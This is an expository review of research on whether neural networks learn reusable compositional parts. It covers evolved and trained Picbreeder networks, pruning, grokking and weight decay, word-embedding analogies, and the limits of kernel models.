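Uselis and colleagues assume in their proof that the vectors are additive for every combination, including those missing from training. McCoy and colleagues show how this assumption can fail with a thought experiment in which word2vec is trained on text that never contains "queen". If the learned vectors are (1, 0) for "man", (3, 0) for "woman" and (1, 2) for "king", then the vector for "queen" would have to be (1, 2) − (1, 0) + (3, 0) = (3, 2) to be additive. But it stays at its random starting point, which might be (−2, 5).

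McCoy and colleagues suggest that larger networks might have a similar problem. If they do, a network could have a perfectly regular code for nouns as subjects and as objects and still lack a usable code for the hedgehog as an object.

Lake and Baroni's SCAN networks give some support to this idea. The researchers measured how similar a network's vectors for different commands were, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are at right angles. The vector for "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to "look" and 0.65 to "walk". "Run twice" was similarly close to "look twice". But the command closest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15, and the nearest neighbors of "jump twice" looked arbitrary. When "jump" occurred in longer commands during training, its vector resembled those of the other verbs. The network seems to have had a regular code for verbs that excluded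 "jump" when the longer commands in training didn't include it.

Networks can fail on new combinations for reasons other than a missing code. In Uselis and colleagues' middle stage, a linear decoder trained on all the combinations could recover both properties of a picture, but the network, which was trained on only some of them, still misclassified many new ones. Its output layer had learned to read the properties only for familiar combinations. By contrast, some of Redhardt and colleagues' networks received the module strengths as a plain list, but the strengths were no longer easy to read in the deeper layers, and these networks failed on new tasks.

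So we can't use the successful tests for reusable parts in list networks and language models to predict how those networks would handle combinations missing from their own training.

Lake and Baroni's later training method avoids the missing entry by changing the meaning of words such as "dax" in every episode, which makes a fixed table of meanings useless. The network has to work out each meaning from the examples in the current episode, and it can do the same for a word that appears only by itself in those examples.

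## A network trained to draw one picture

Lake and Baroni's network had to recombine familiar words because every episode was different. A network that learns a single picture is at the opposite extreme, because the picture never changes and has no missing combinations. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a network to draw a skull and compared it with a network that draws almost exactly the same skull but was made without gradient descent.

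### Breeding a skull

The other network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures the way others breed dogs. A small neural network generates each picture. It takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the center, and outputs the pixel's color. The picture therefore shows the network's response to every possible input. Researchers can also draw a picture of each hidden unit by plotting its activation at every pixel.

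The units use several nonlinear functions, including sines and the bell-shaped Gaussian. A Gaussian has the same value for x and −x, so a unit that computes Gaussian(x) gives the same output at mirrored points on the left and right sides of the picture.

A Picbreeder user saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents. An algorithm called NEAT then produced the next 15 by randomly changing the weights of the parents' networks and occasionally adding a unit or a connection. Users could publish their pictures for others to breed further. In the skull's lineage, left-right symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, and the skull appeared after 74 generations. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, note that the skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish, so the people who chose them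 were not trying to breed a skull.

### The same skull by gradient descent

Kumar and colleagues first gave the evolved network new random weights and trained it with its wiring unchanged. All three runs got stuck and never reproduced the skull. They then rewrote the evolved network as a multi-layer perceptron, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. With most of its weights set to zero, the perceptron computes exactly what the original network did. They replaced all of the perceptron's weights with random ones and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the skull's colors at all 256 × 256 pixels. It reproduced the skull almost perfectly.

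Inside the evolved network, symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patchworks with fine detail that the skull doesn't have, and the two sides match only at the output. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. Trained networks that used only ReLU as their nonlinear function were also disorganized.

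They call a representation fractured if it encodes the same regularity separately in several places, and entangled if features that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

### Changing one weight at a time

Two networks can have the same output but respond differently to a change in one weight. A simple example from Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, is the V-shaped function y = |x|. One network might compute it as

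k(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x))

and another as

a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x)

With k, a and b all equal to 1, the two networks have identical outputs. Raising k to 1.2 makes both arms of the V steeper, because the first network represents the symmetry once. Raising a to 1.2 changes only the right arm, because the second network's arms matched only while a and b were equal.

Kumar and colleagues did the same with the skulls, changing one weight in small steps and redrawing the picture each time. In the evolved skull network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In the evolved apple network, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, changing any weight distorts the picture in ways that make no sense for a skull.

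The trained network might still have a tidy code that isn't visible in its individual units, since a regular code mixed across many units can look like noise. To check, Kumar and colleagues redrew the trained skull network's activations along the directions in which they vary most, which made them only slightly more orderly. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, which amounts to changing one weight after a random rotation of the code. The evolved network still produced sensible variations, and the trained one still produced distortions. If the trained network were just a rotated version of a tidy one, the two should have behaved alike. These checks test for rotations, but not for the stretching that McCoy and colleagues' formula also allows.

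The difference affects later learning. Lehman and Stanley took networks that computed |x| and repeatedly trained them toward a new slope and back, using only the right half of the V, then tested them on the left half. Hand-built networks that used the V's symmetry forgot much less than networks trained from scratch. Evolved picture networks showed a similar advantage over trained copies. The advantage depends on the new task fitting the network's structure, and even a change that fits can break the structure if it is too large.

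### Where the tidiness came from

Woolley and Stanley's experiment suggests that poor structure comes from aiming at a fixed picture rather than from gradient descent. They ran the same evolutionary algorithm, but pictures were selected automatically for their resemblance to a target instead of by people. With the skull as the target, all 20 runs failed, although each had 30,000 generations of 150 pictures. With a simple crescent, 11 of 20 runs succeeded, but their networks averaged about 26 connections, compared with seven in the original. Evolution toward a fixed picture also produced wasteful networks, then, though size is only a rough sign of fracture.

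Moreover, the original skull was bred on Picbreeder. Lehman and Stanley explain that breeding there favors networks in which random changes lead to varied pictures that people find interesting. Suppose two networks draw the same face, but most mutations ruin the picture in one and produce a new expression in the other. The second will have more appealing offspring, so users are more likely to continue its line. Kumar and colleagues tested networks by changing a weight and looking at the picture, which closely resembles what happened in every generation of breeding. The evolved network had long been selected for doing well on such a test, while the trained network's loss never depended on it.

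People may also have favored symmetry because they find it attractive. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models choose the pictures. The goal of this version is to recreate the conditions of the original rather than the quality of its networks, so it doesn't settle whether tidy networks require people to choose the pictures.

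### Wiring, pruning and depth

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* whether the evolved network's wiring could help gradient descent. They started from the rewritten network and kept the weights that were exactly 0 or 1, which encode the wiring. They gave the other weights new random values and trained them. With suitable settings, some hidden units became symmetric, but the result was sensitive to those settings and less orderly than the original.

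The wiring probably supplies part of this symmetry. A unit that computes Gaussian(ax + by) is left-right symmetric only if a or b is zero. Random weights are almost never exactly zero, and training is unlikely to make them so. But a missing connection is a weight fixed at zero, so a Gaussian unit connected only to x is symmetric whatever its remaining weight. This experiment is therefore partly a case of built-in rather than unforced structure.

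Do and colleagues also looked for structure without using the evolved wiring. They trained a dense network, paired each unit with the unit in its layer whose activations were most similar, and removed one of the two at random if the similarity passed a threshold. They trained the network further and repeated the process. Two rounds reduced the skull network from 5,477 weights to 1,404 and then to 343, and the remaining units showed much clearer symmetry.

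Each round left about a quarter of the weights, roughly what removing half of the units in every layer would do. The threshold was also low, since a similarity of 0.05 (where 1 means identical) was enough in a layer with 20 active units. Three standard pruning methods didn't reveal comparable structure at similar sizes, so the number of weights isn't all that matters. But none of these comparisons removed half the units at random, which would show how much choosing units by similarity contributes.

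To put a number on the structure, Do and colleagues added 0.5 to each nonzero weight in turn and had a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, compare the pictures before and after. The score is

number of weights that pass ÷ number of nonzero weights

where a weight passes if the changed picture still shows the same object. The table gives the scores for networks trained with two versions of gradient descent, Adam and Muon. The last row appears to be for the original evolved networks.

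| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard pruning methods | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Similarity pruning with Adam | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Similarity pruning with Muon | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Similarity pruning with a more exact Muon | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Evolved networks | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

Even the best pruned network scored less than half as much as the evolved one. The scores are hard to interpret, though. Do and colleagues write that a "yes" from the model means the object is still recognizable, but under the prompt in their appendix, "yes" means the picture has changed in a meaningful way, which could be the mouth opening or the skull falling apart. Under the definition in the main text, a weight with no effect would also get a "yes". Adding 0.5 to a weight also disturbs a network with small weights more than one with large weights. The ranking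 of the networks is better evidence than the exact scores, because it matches what Do and colleagues saw in pictures of the hidden units.

The structure also depended on the network's depth. For the skull, it appeared with 12 layers but not with 11 or 13. The butterfly and the apple had their own best depths. Do and colleagues attribute this to structured solutions making up a smaller share of all solutions as networks grow larger than necessary. They also found that harder-to-compress pictures tend to need more layers, but their prediction has a margin of six layers either way, which is wide given that a change of one layer can remove the structure. Pruning and a search for the right depth also produced some structure in networks that drew a car and a cat. The results were weaker for a photograph-like butterfly against a background.

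So gradient descent can produce networks more like the evolved ones when researchers restrict its options. Pruning is itself a form of pressure, because it removes the spare units that let a network compute the same thing twice.

### What one picture can't teach

Training a network to draw one picture does little to make it reuse anything. The evolved skull network has 57 connections, while the dense network has 5,477 weights, enough to draw each side separately. Every pixel was in the training data, so a network that stored the sides separately never had to draw a pixel it hadn't been trained on.

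The skull's symmetry is visible in the picture, so the trained network's failure to represent it is good evidence that gradient descent doesn't automatically find the simplest description of its data. The missing control over the mouth is weaker evidence, because a still picture doesn't show that a mouth can open while the eyes stay the same. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that even the most compressed description of the skull might leave out such movements. Several simple descriptions can also fit the same data. For example, Lehman and Stanley point out that between −1 and 1, |x| is identical to part of a repeating triangle wave.

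The result seems to conflict with that of Shai and colleagues, whose transformers kept five processes apart although a joint code would have predicted just as well. But those processes varied independently over many sequences, so the data contained evidence that they were separate, whereas the skull's features never varied. The architectures also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that variation caused the difference in results.

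Kumar and colleagues suggest, but did not try, training one network on many skulls to see whether it eventually learns a single representation of their symmetry. Do and colleagues trained one network on the skull, the butterfly and the apple together, and found no compositional structure even after pruning. Three unrelated objects offer far less variety than the combinations that helped networks in other experiments, so this result is weak evidence about what training on many skulls would do.

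Even the evolved skull shows only part of what a language of thought requires. Gaussian(x) lets a network reuse a pattern on both sides by discarding which side a pixel is on. A language of thought has to reuse "cats" while recording whether the cats are the subject or the object. None of these experiments tested whether a network could put a familiar part into a new role, such as drawing the skull's eye where its mouth was.

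### Adding a reward for order

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the loss but kept the picture the same. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations. The first network had to draw a butterfly while keeping its activations easy to reconstruct. It still learned by gradient descent, but its hidden units followed the butterfly's symmetry much more closely than with the original loss.

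The same method sped up grokking, or late generalization, in a small transformer that learned division modulo 97, where answers wrap around after 96. With the extra loss and a penalty on large weights, the transformer typically reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the steps it needed with the penalty alone.

Kumar and colleagues had speculated that good representations might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's. Sheppard and colleagues' results suggest that a different loss may be enough. But the loss the researchers chose still pushes the network toward order, even though the training data doesn't.

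### From small pictures to large models

Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that training toward a fixed objective also tends to produce fractured and entangled representations in large models. They suspect this could limit how well models generalize, create and keep learning. In an August 2025 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 316*), Stanley agreed that the picture networks are tiny and that nobody has shown how far the problem extends to language models. Some critics had told him that a messy representation might be good in ways people don't understand. He found this implausible, because mixing up independent features makes a system harder to build on.

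Most of the evidence about language models comes from their answers. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but got three chickens, two ducks and four geese wrong every time. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that it had separate procedures for adding different things. It could also have had one procedure that received poor information about the animals. GPT-4 solved both problems, and Kumar and colleagues say it could have either unified the procedures or learned enough separate ones. Correct answers therefore can't count against the hypothesis, and tests of it have to look inside the models.

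Evidence from inside language models is mixed. Feng and Steinhardt's binding labels worked even when they came from a task about a different subject, which is hard to explain if a model has a separate mechanism for each subject. Sheppard and colleagues mention Cammarata's recent suggestion that networks' representations are easier to understand than researchers had thought. But a representation can be easy to understand and still be fractured if several neurons each do the same job in different contexts.

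The Othello network shows why a tidy code is not enough. A linear map can read the board from the network's vectors, but Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis that found the network working out the board with many narrow rules. One rule applies only when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. A person would use one rule for every line on the board. The network had trained on millions of varied games, so its narrow rules can't be due to seeing only one example.

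## Why gradient descent might favour structure the data do not require

Some of the networks in earlier experiments learned reusable parts even though an unstructured solution would have fitted their training data. The most obvious explanation is that structure saves space. Redhardt and colleagues proved how much it can save for the tasks they built from modules. To approximate every task in a family with M modules to within an error of ε, a multi-layer perceptron needs a number of neurons that grows no faster than

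1/√ε + M

The first term depends on the accuracy and the second on the number of modules. The number of ways to combine the modules doesn't appear in either term.

Suppose each task turns on six of 32 modules and leaves the rest off. There are 32!/(6! × 26!) = 906,192 possible combinations. A network that memorized them would need a table with an entry for each one, whereas a network that learned the modules would need only the 32 modules and a method for combining them. Doubling the number of modules to 64 would make the table about 83 times as large, with 74,974,368 entries.

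The size of this saving depends on the data, because a network only has to memorize the combinations that occur in training. If only 20 of the 906,192 occur, a table of 20 entries is smaller than a list of 32 modules. If each task uses a single module, there are only 32 tasks and the two solutions store the same amount. In the Othello network, 67 reusable codes would have replaced 192 separate ones, a much smaller saving. The saving also depends on the answers following a rule, because if each combination had an arbitrary answer, even a network that had learned every module would need the table.

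However, the loss is the same whether a network uses its spare neurons to store a table or leaves them idle. The theorem shows that a compact solution exists, but Redhardt and colleagues leave open when gradient descent is certain to find it. Something in training has to make the compact solution more likely. Learning speed is one candidate, because each module would be used in about one in five training examples, and each table entry in one in 906,192. But in the best-studied case, networks learn the table first.

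### Grokking

Small networks trained on modular addition can show an effect called grokking. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 7 = 3 on a 12-hour clock. Power and colleagues discovered that a small network trained on some of the possible sums can memorize them while getting most of the others wrong. Much later, even though it already gets every training sum right, it starts to get the others right too.

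Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this late switch to weight decay. With this penalty on large weights, training minimizes

L = L_data + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where L_data is the loss on the training answers, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. The network gives each possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Once the training answers are right, larger scores still lower L_data by making the network more confident, but they usually take larger weights. A solution that gets the same scores from smaller weights therefore has a lower total loss. Varma and colleagues call such a solution more efficient. In their account, gradient descent memorizes first because that is faster, and then shifts weight to the general solution if that solution is more efficient.

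Which solution is more efficient depends on the amount of data. Memorizing requires larger weights with every additional example, while a general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples it covers. To test the claim about memorizing, Varma and colleagues trained networks on sums with random answers, which no rule can predict. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, while networks that had learned the general solution did not.

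The researchers also took networks that had learned all 12,769 sums of two numbers on a 113-hour clock and trained them further on only some of the sums. Below a certain number of sums, accuracy on the rest fell to nearly zero. This threshold was the same at every strength of weight decay. They had predicted this because the strength doesn't affect which solution is more efficient. These networks already had the general solution, so the difficulty of finding it can't explain why they lost it. Training removed it when there were too few sums for it to be more efficient than memorizing.

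Near the threshold, the two solutions should be about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues trained 200 new networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, and at least six ended with a clear mixture of the two, getting some but not all of the new sums right.

### Are smaller weights the cause?

Later experiments confirm that weight decay matters in many settings. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tried eight strengths of weight decay with ten runs each. No run generalized at the two weakest, every run did at the next four, and only three of 20 did at the two strongest. Within the range where every run generalized, ten times as much weight decay made networks generalize about six times sooner. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) followed 14 runs that generalized late, and in every one the weights were smaller overall when the network generalized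 than when it had finished memorizing.

Smaller weights could also be a result of generalization rather than its cause. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that finding the general solution may be what allows the weights to shrink without harming accuracy. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks learned modular arithmetic without weight decay while their weights kept growing. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues that weight decay mainly prevents rounding errors and stops networks from lowering their loss just by scaling up their scores.

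Other penalties can have the same effect. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours setting many weights to zero. Their networks still generalised late, even though the sum of squared weights grew. In their theory, a penalty leads to the general solution if that solution has the property the penalty favours, and halving the penalty's strength doubles the delay before the network generalises.

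A more direct test is to fix the overall size of the weights, which Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) did in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* by rescaling them after every training step. Given enough time, the network generalized at whatever size they chose, but making the weights 10% larger roughly doubled the time it took. This result is compatible with the efficiency account, because a network whose total weight is fixed can still get larger scores by moving weight from the memorized solution to the general one.

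The learning rule matters as well. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that networks trained by backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, generalized late on modular addition. Networks trained with several rules that don't follow the exact gradient memorized the training sums but had not generalized after 15,000 passes through them. This fits the weight-decay account, in which weight decay removes weight that doesn't affect the training answers once they are right. An update that isn't the gradient of the loss can keep adding that weight back.

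Weight decay can also work against the general solution. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyzes a model whose input has one informative feature and many noise features. The right answer y is either 1 or −1, and the informative feature is εy, where ε is small. The model multiplies this feature by two weights, u and v, so it needs uv = 1/ε to produce y. With ε = 0.01, the smallest possible sum of squares for these two weights is 200, at u = v = 10. The noise features can fit many of the training answers by chance with much smaller weights. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, the model generalized late without weight decay, but a weight decay of only 0.001 stopped it from learning the informative feature at all.

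Weight decay favors whichever solution needs smaller weights, but other things can also favor a general solution. Li and Webb's networks developed their late abstract mechanism without weight decay, and the transformers of Shai and colleagues learned to track five processes separately without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to weight decay's.

Grokking is also only indirect evidence about a language of thought. Nanda and colleagues found that a network's general solution to modular addition represents numbers as waves of a few frequencies and combines them with a trigonometric identity. The network replaces a table of memorised answers with a rule, but it doesn't put reusable fillers into roles, as a language of thought would.

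### How common are structured solutions?

Even without any penalty, gradient descent might find structure simply because many of the available solutions have it. Do and colleagues, who pruned the skull networks, estimated what share do. They considered all the weight settings that give a network a low loss and asked what fraction of this region, measured by volume, contains compositional solutions. For a task made of P basic parts and a network with L layers of W units, their proof leads to an upper limit of

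W! / ((W − P)! × W^(PL))

The numerator counts the ways to assign each part to its own unit in the first layer. The denominator counts the ways to place copies of the parts, including redundant ones, anywhere in the network. With three parts and two layers of six units, the limit is (6 × 5 × 4)/6⁶, or about 0.26%. Doubling the width lowers it to about 0.04%, and adding a third layer instead lowers it to about 0.001%. On this argument, larger networks should be less likely to find structure.

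Do and colleagues also claim that at the best size the share approaches one, which would force gradient descent to find a compositional solution. Their table contradicts this, since it gives the same 0.26% for three parts. The formula in their main text has a smaller exponent, P(L − 1), but still gives only 56%. That figure is also an upper limit, so the actual share could be much lower.

The argument relies on strong assumptions. One is that every redundant arrangement takes up at least as much volume as a tidy one. Another is that a solution is compositional only if each unit has few incoming connections. A tensor product code mixed across all of a layer's units would not count as compositional, even though later layers can use it just as well. The argument may therefore leave out most of the codes that matter for a language of thought. This could be why Redhardt and colleagues' larger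 networks handled new combinations better, even though the argument suggests they should have been less structured.

The volume of a set of solutions gives the probability of finding them only if training picks solutions at random from the whole region. Do and colleagues recognize this and add that compositional solutions should be flatter, meaning that small changes to the weights harm performance less. Gradient descent often ends in flat regions, so it might find compositional solutions more often than their volume suggests.

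A test of these ideas used small networks that drew combinations of three striped patterns. Structure was most common at the predicted width of six units, and the structured solutions were flatter than the unstructured ones. But each network received three separate inputs indicating which patterns to draw, so it didn't have to discover the parts. The test also included only ten runs for each network size.

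### Structure that comes from the text

For language, the explanation may lie in the statistics of the text. Systems such as word2vec learn only from which words occur near each other, yet "king" minus "man" plus "woman" often lands near "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives this pattern from the assumption that each word has attributes, such as royal or female, and that each attribute multiplies the word's chance of occurring near a given other word by its own factor.

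Suppose royal words are eight times as likely as average to occur near "prince", and other words half as likely. Suppose also that being male doubles the chance and being female halves it:

| Word | Factors | Product | Logarithm (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | 8 × 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Queen | 8 × 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| Man | 1/2 × 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Woman | 1/2 × 1/2 | 1/4 | −2 |

The logarithms fit the analogy because 4 − 0 + (−2) = 2, the value for "queen", whereas the products give 16 − 1 + 1/4 = 15.25 rather than 4. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and the calculation with logarithms works for any other neighboring word too. On Wikipedia text, word vectors based on logarithms solved more analogies than vectors based on the raw ratios.

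The pattern survives even if researchers remove from the text every pairing of a male word with its female counterpart, such as "king" with "queen". Whether a word refers to royalty affects how often it occurs near thousands of other words, so plenty of evidence remains. In McCoy and colleagues' thought experiment, however, the word "queen" never occurs at all.

Similar regularities can produce other shapes. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proved that this pattern arranges the months' vectors in a circle, and they found such a circle in large language models too. In word vectors of moderate length, the circle remained after they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry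 in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends this approach to hierarchies of concepts.

Nobody designed word-vector systems to produce analogies, but under Korchinski and colleagues' assumption the training data require them. Training adjusts the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors approaches a logarithm calculated from how often the words occur together. If the dot products match these logarithms exactly, the vectors for the four words in an analogy must fit it exactly too. An unstructured set of vectors would have a higher loss, so gradient descent is not favouring structure over an equally good alternative here.

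*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that gradient descent favours linear representations of concepts in a simplified version of next-token prediction. The proof assumes that only one of the model's two sets of vectors is trained while the other stays fixed.

Co-occurrence can explain how the attributes of one word add together, but not how the words of a sentence bind to their roles. "Cats" occurs near "dogs" as often as "dogs" occurs near "cats", so these counts contain no information about which animal chases the other.

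### What additive codes can't compute

Even if training produces a code with reusable parts, the network may be unable to use it for every task. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) studied this in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* using kernel models. These are simplified networks whose internal features stay fixed while gradient descent trains only the output weights. Some very wide networks behave approximately like kernel models. When the output weights start at zero, gradient descent finds the smallest ones that fit the training data.

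Lippl and Stachenfeld gave the models codes in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. A tensor product representation meets this condition if its filler vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, and its role vectors are too. They proved that the model's output for an input with two parts, a and b, has the form

f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b)

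The last term is a value for that pair. It lets the model memorize any training data, but it is zero for pairs that never occurred in training. For those pairs, the model can only add up one value for each part.

A model whose output for a new pair AB is f₁(A) + f₂(B) cannot do some simple reasoning. Suppose A and B belong to one group, D and E to another, and a positive output means that two items belong together. The outputs for AB and DE should be positive, so their sum, f₁(A) + f₂(B) + f₁(D) + f₂(E), should be positive. The outputs for AE and DB should be negative, but they add up to the same sum. If all four pairs are new, no choice of values can get them all right, even if the training pairs contain enough information to work out the groups. The model can still rank items, because it can subtract one item's value from the other's.

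Networks that adjust their internal features can escape this limit. Li and Webb's networks learned to compare tokens in new combinations, though using the same token vectors in every position probably helped them.

### When small weights favor the wrong solution

Kernel models can also fail on tasks that only require addition. In one task, each input has two symbols with hidden values from −4 to 4, and the model must output their sum. It trains only on pairs in which at least one value is 0. Suppose the code devotes 40% of its strength to each symbol and 20% to the particular pair. When trained on the pair (4, 0), the model assigns two thirds of the 4 to the first symbol and one third to the pair, because spreading a value over several weights makes the sum of their squares smaller. It has no learned contribution for the new pair (4, 2), so it adds only two thirds of each value and outputs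 4 instead of 6.

Gradient descent's bias toward small weights therefore produces a mixture of rule-following and memorization. Lippl and Stachenfeld found a similar error in deep networks that added the values of two images. The networks' answers for new pairs were too small, but training on more pairs reduced the error. Networks that read handwritten digits made larger errors when the two digits were closer together, because their internal representations then encoded more about the pair and less about each digit.

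A shortcut can also be easier to learn than the rule. In another task, each input has a context and two features, and the context determines which feature gives the answer. Each feature points to category 1 or category 2. In the hardest version, training leaves out every input whose first feature points to category 2 and whose second points to category 1. This leaves three combinations of features:

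| First feature | Second feature | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A model that ignores the features and answers 1 in context 1 and 2 in context 2 is right on two thirds of the training examples. It can memorize the remaining third, but the shortcut gives the wrong answer on every input that training left out. Image-recognition networks trained on this version did worse than chance on those inputs. They did better than chance when training left out fewer combinations, which made the context less useful on its own.

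The kernel models' architecture also affected which solution they learned. In the hardest version, they got either all or none of the new inputs right, depending on the number of layers and the nonlinear function that produced their fixed features. With very many layers, a network with random weights represents almost only whole combinations, so training its output layer amounts to filling in a table. The table is the simple solution for such a network, even if a shallower network could fit the same data more easily with a rule.
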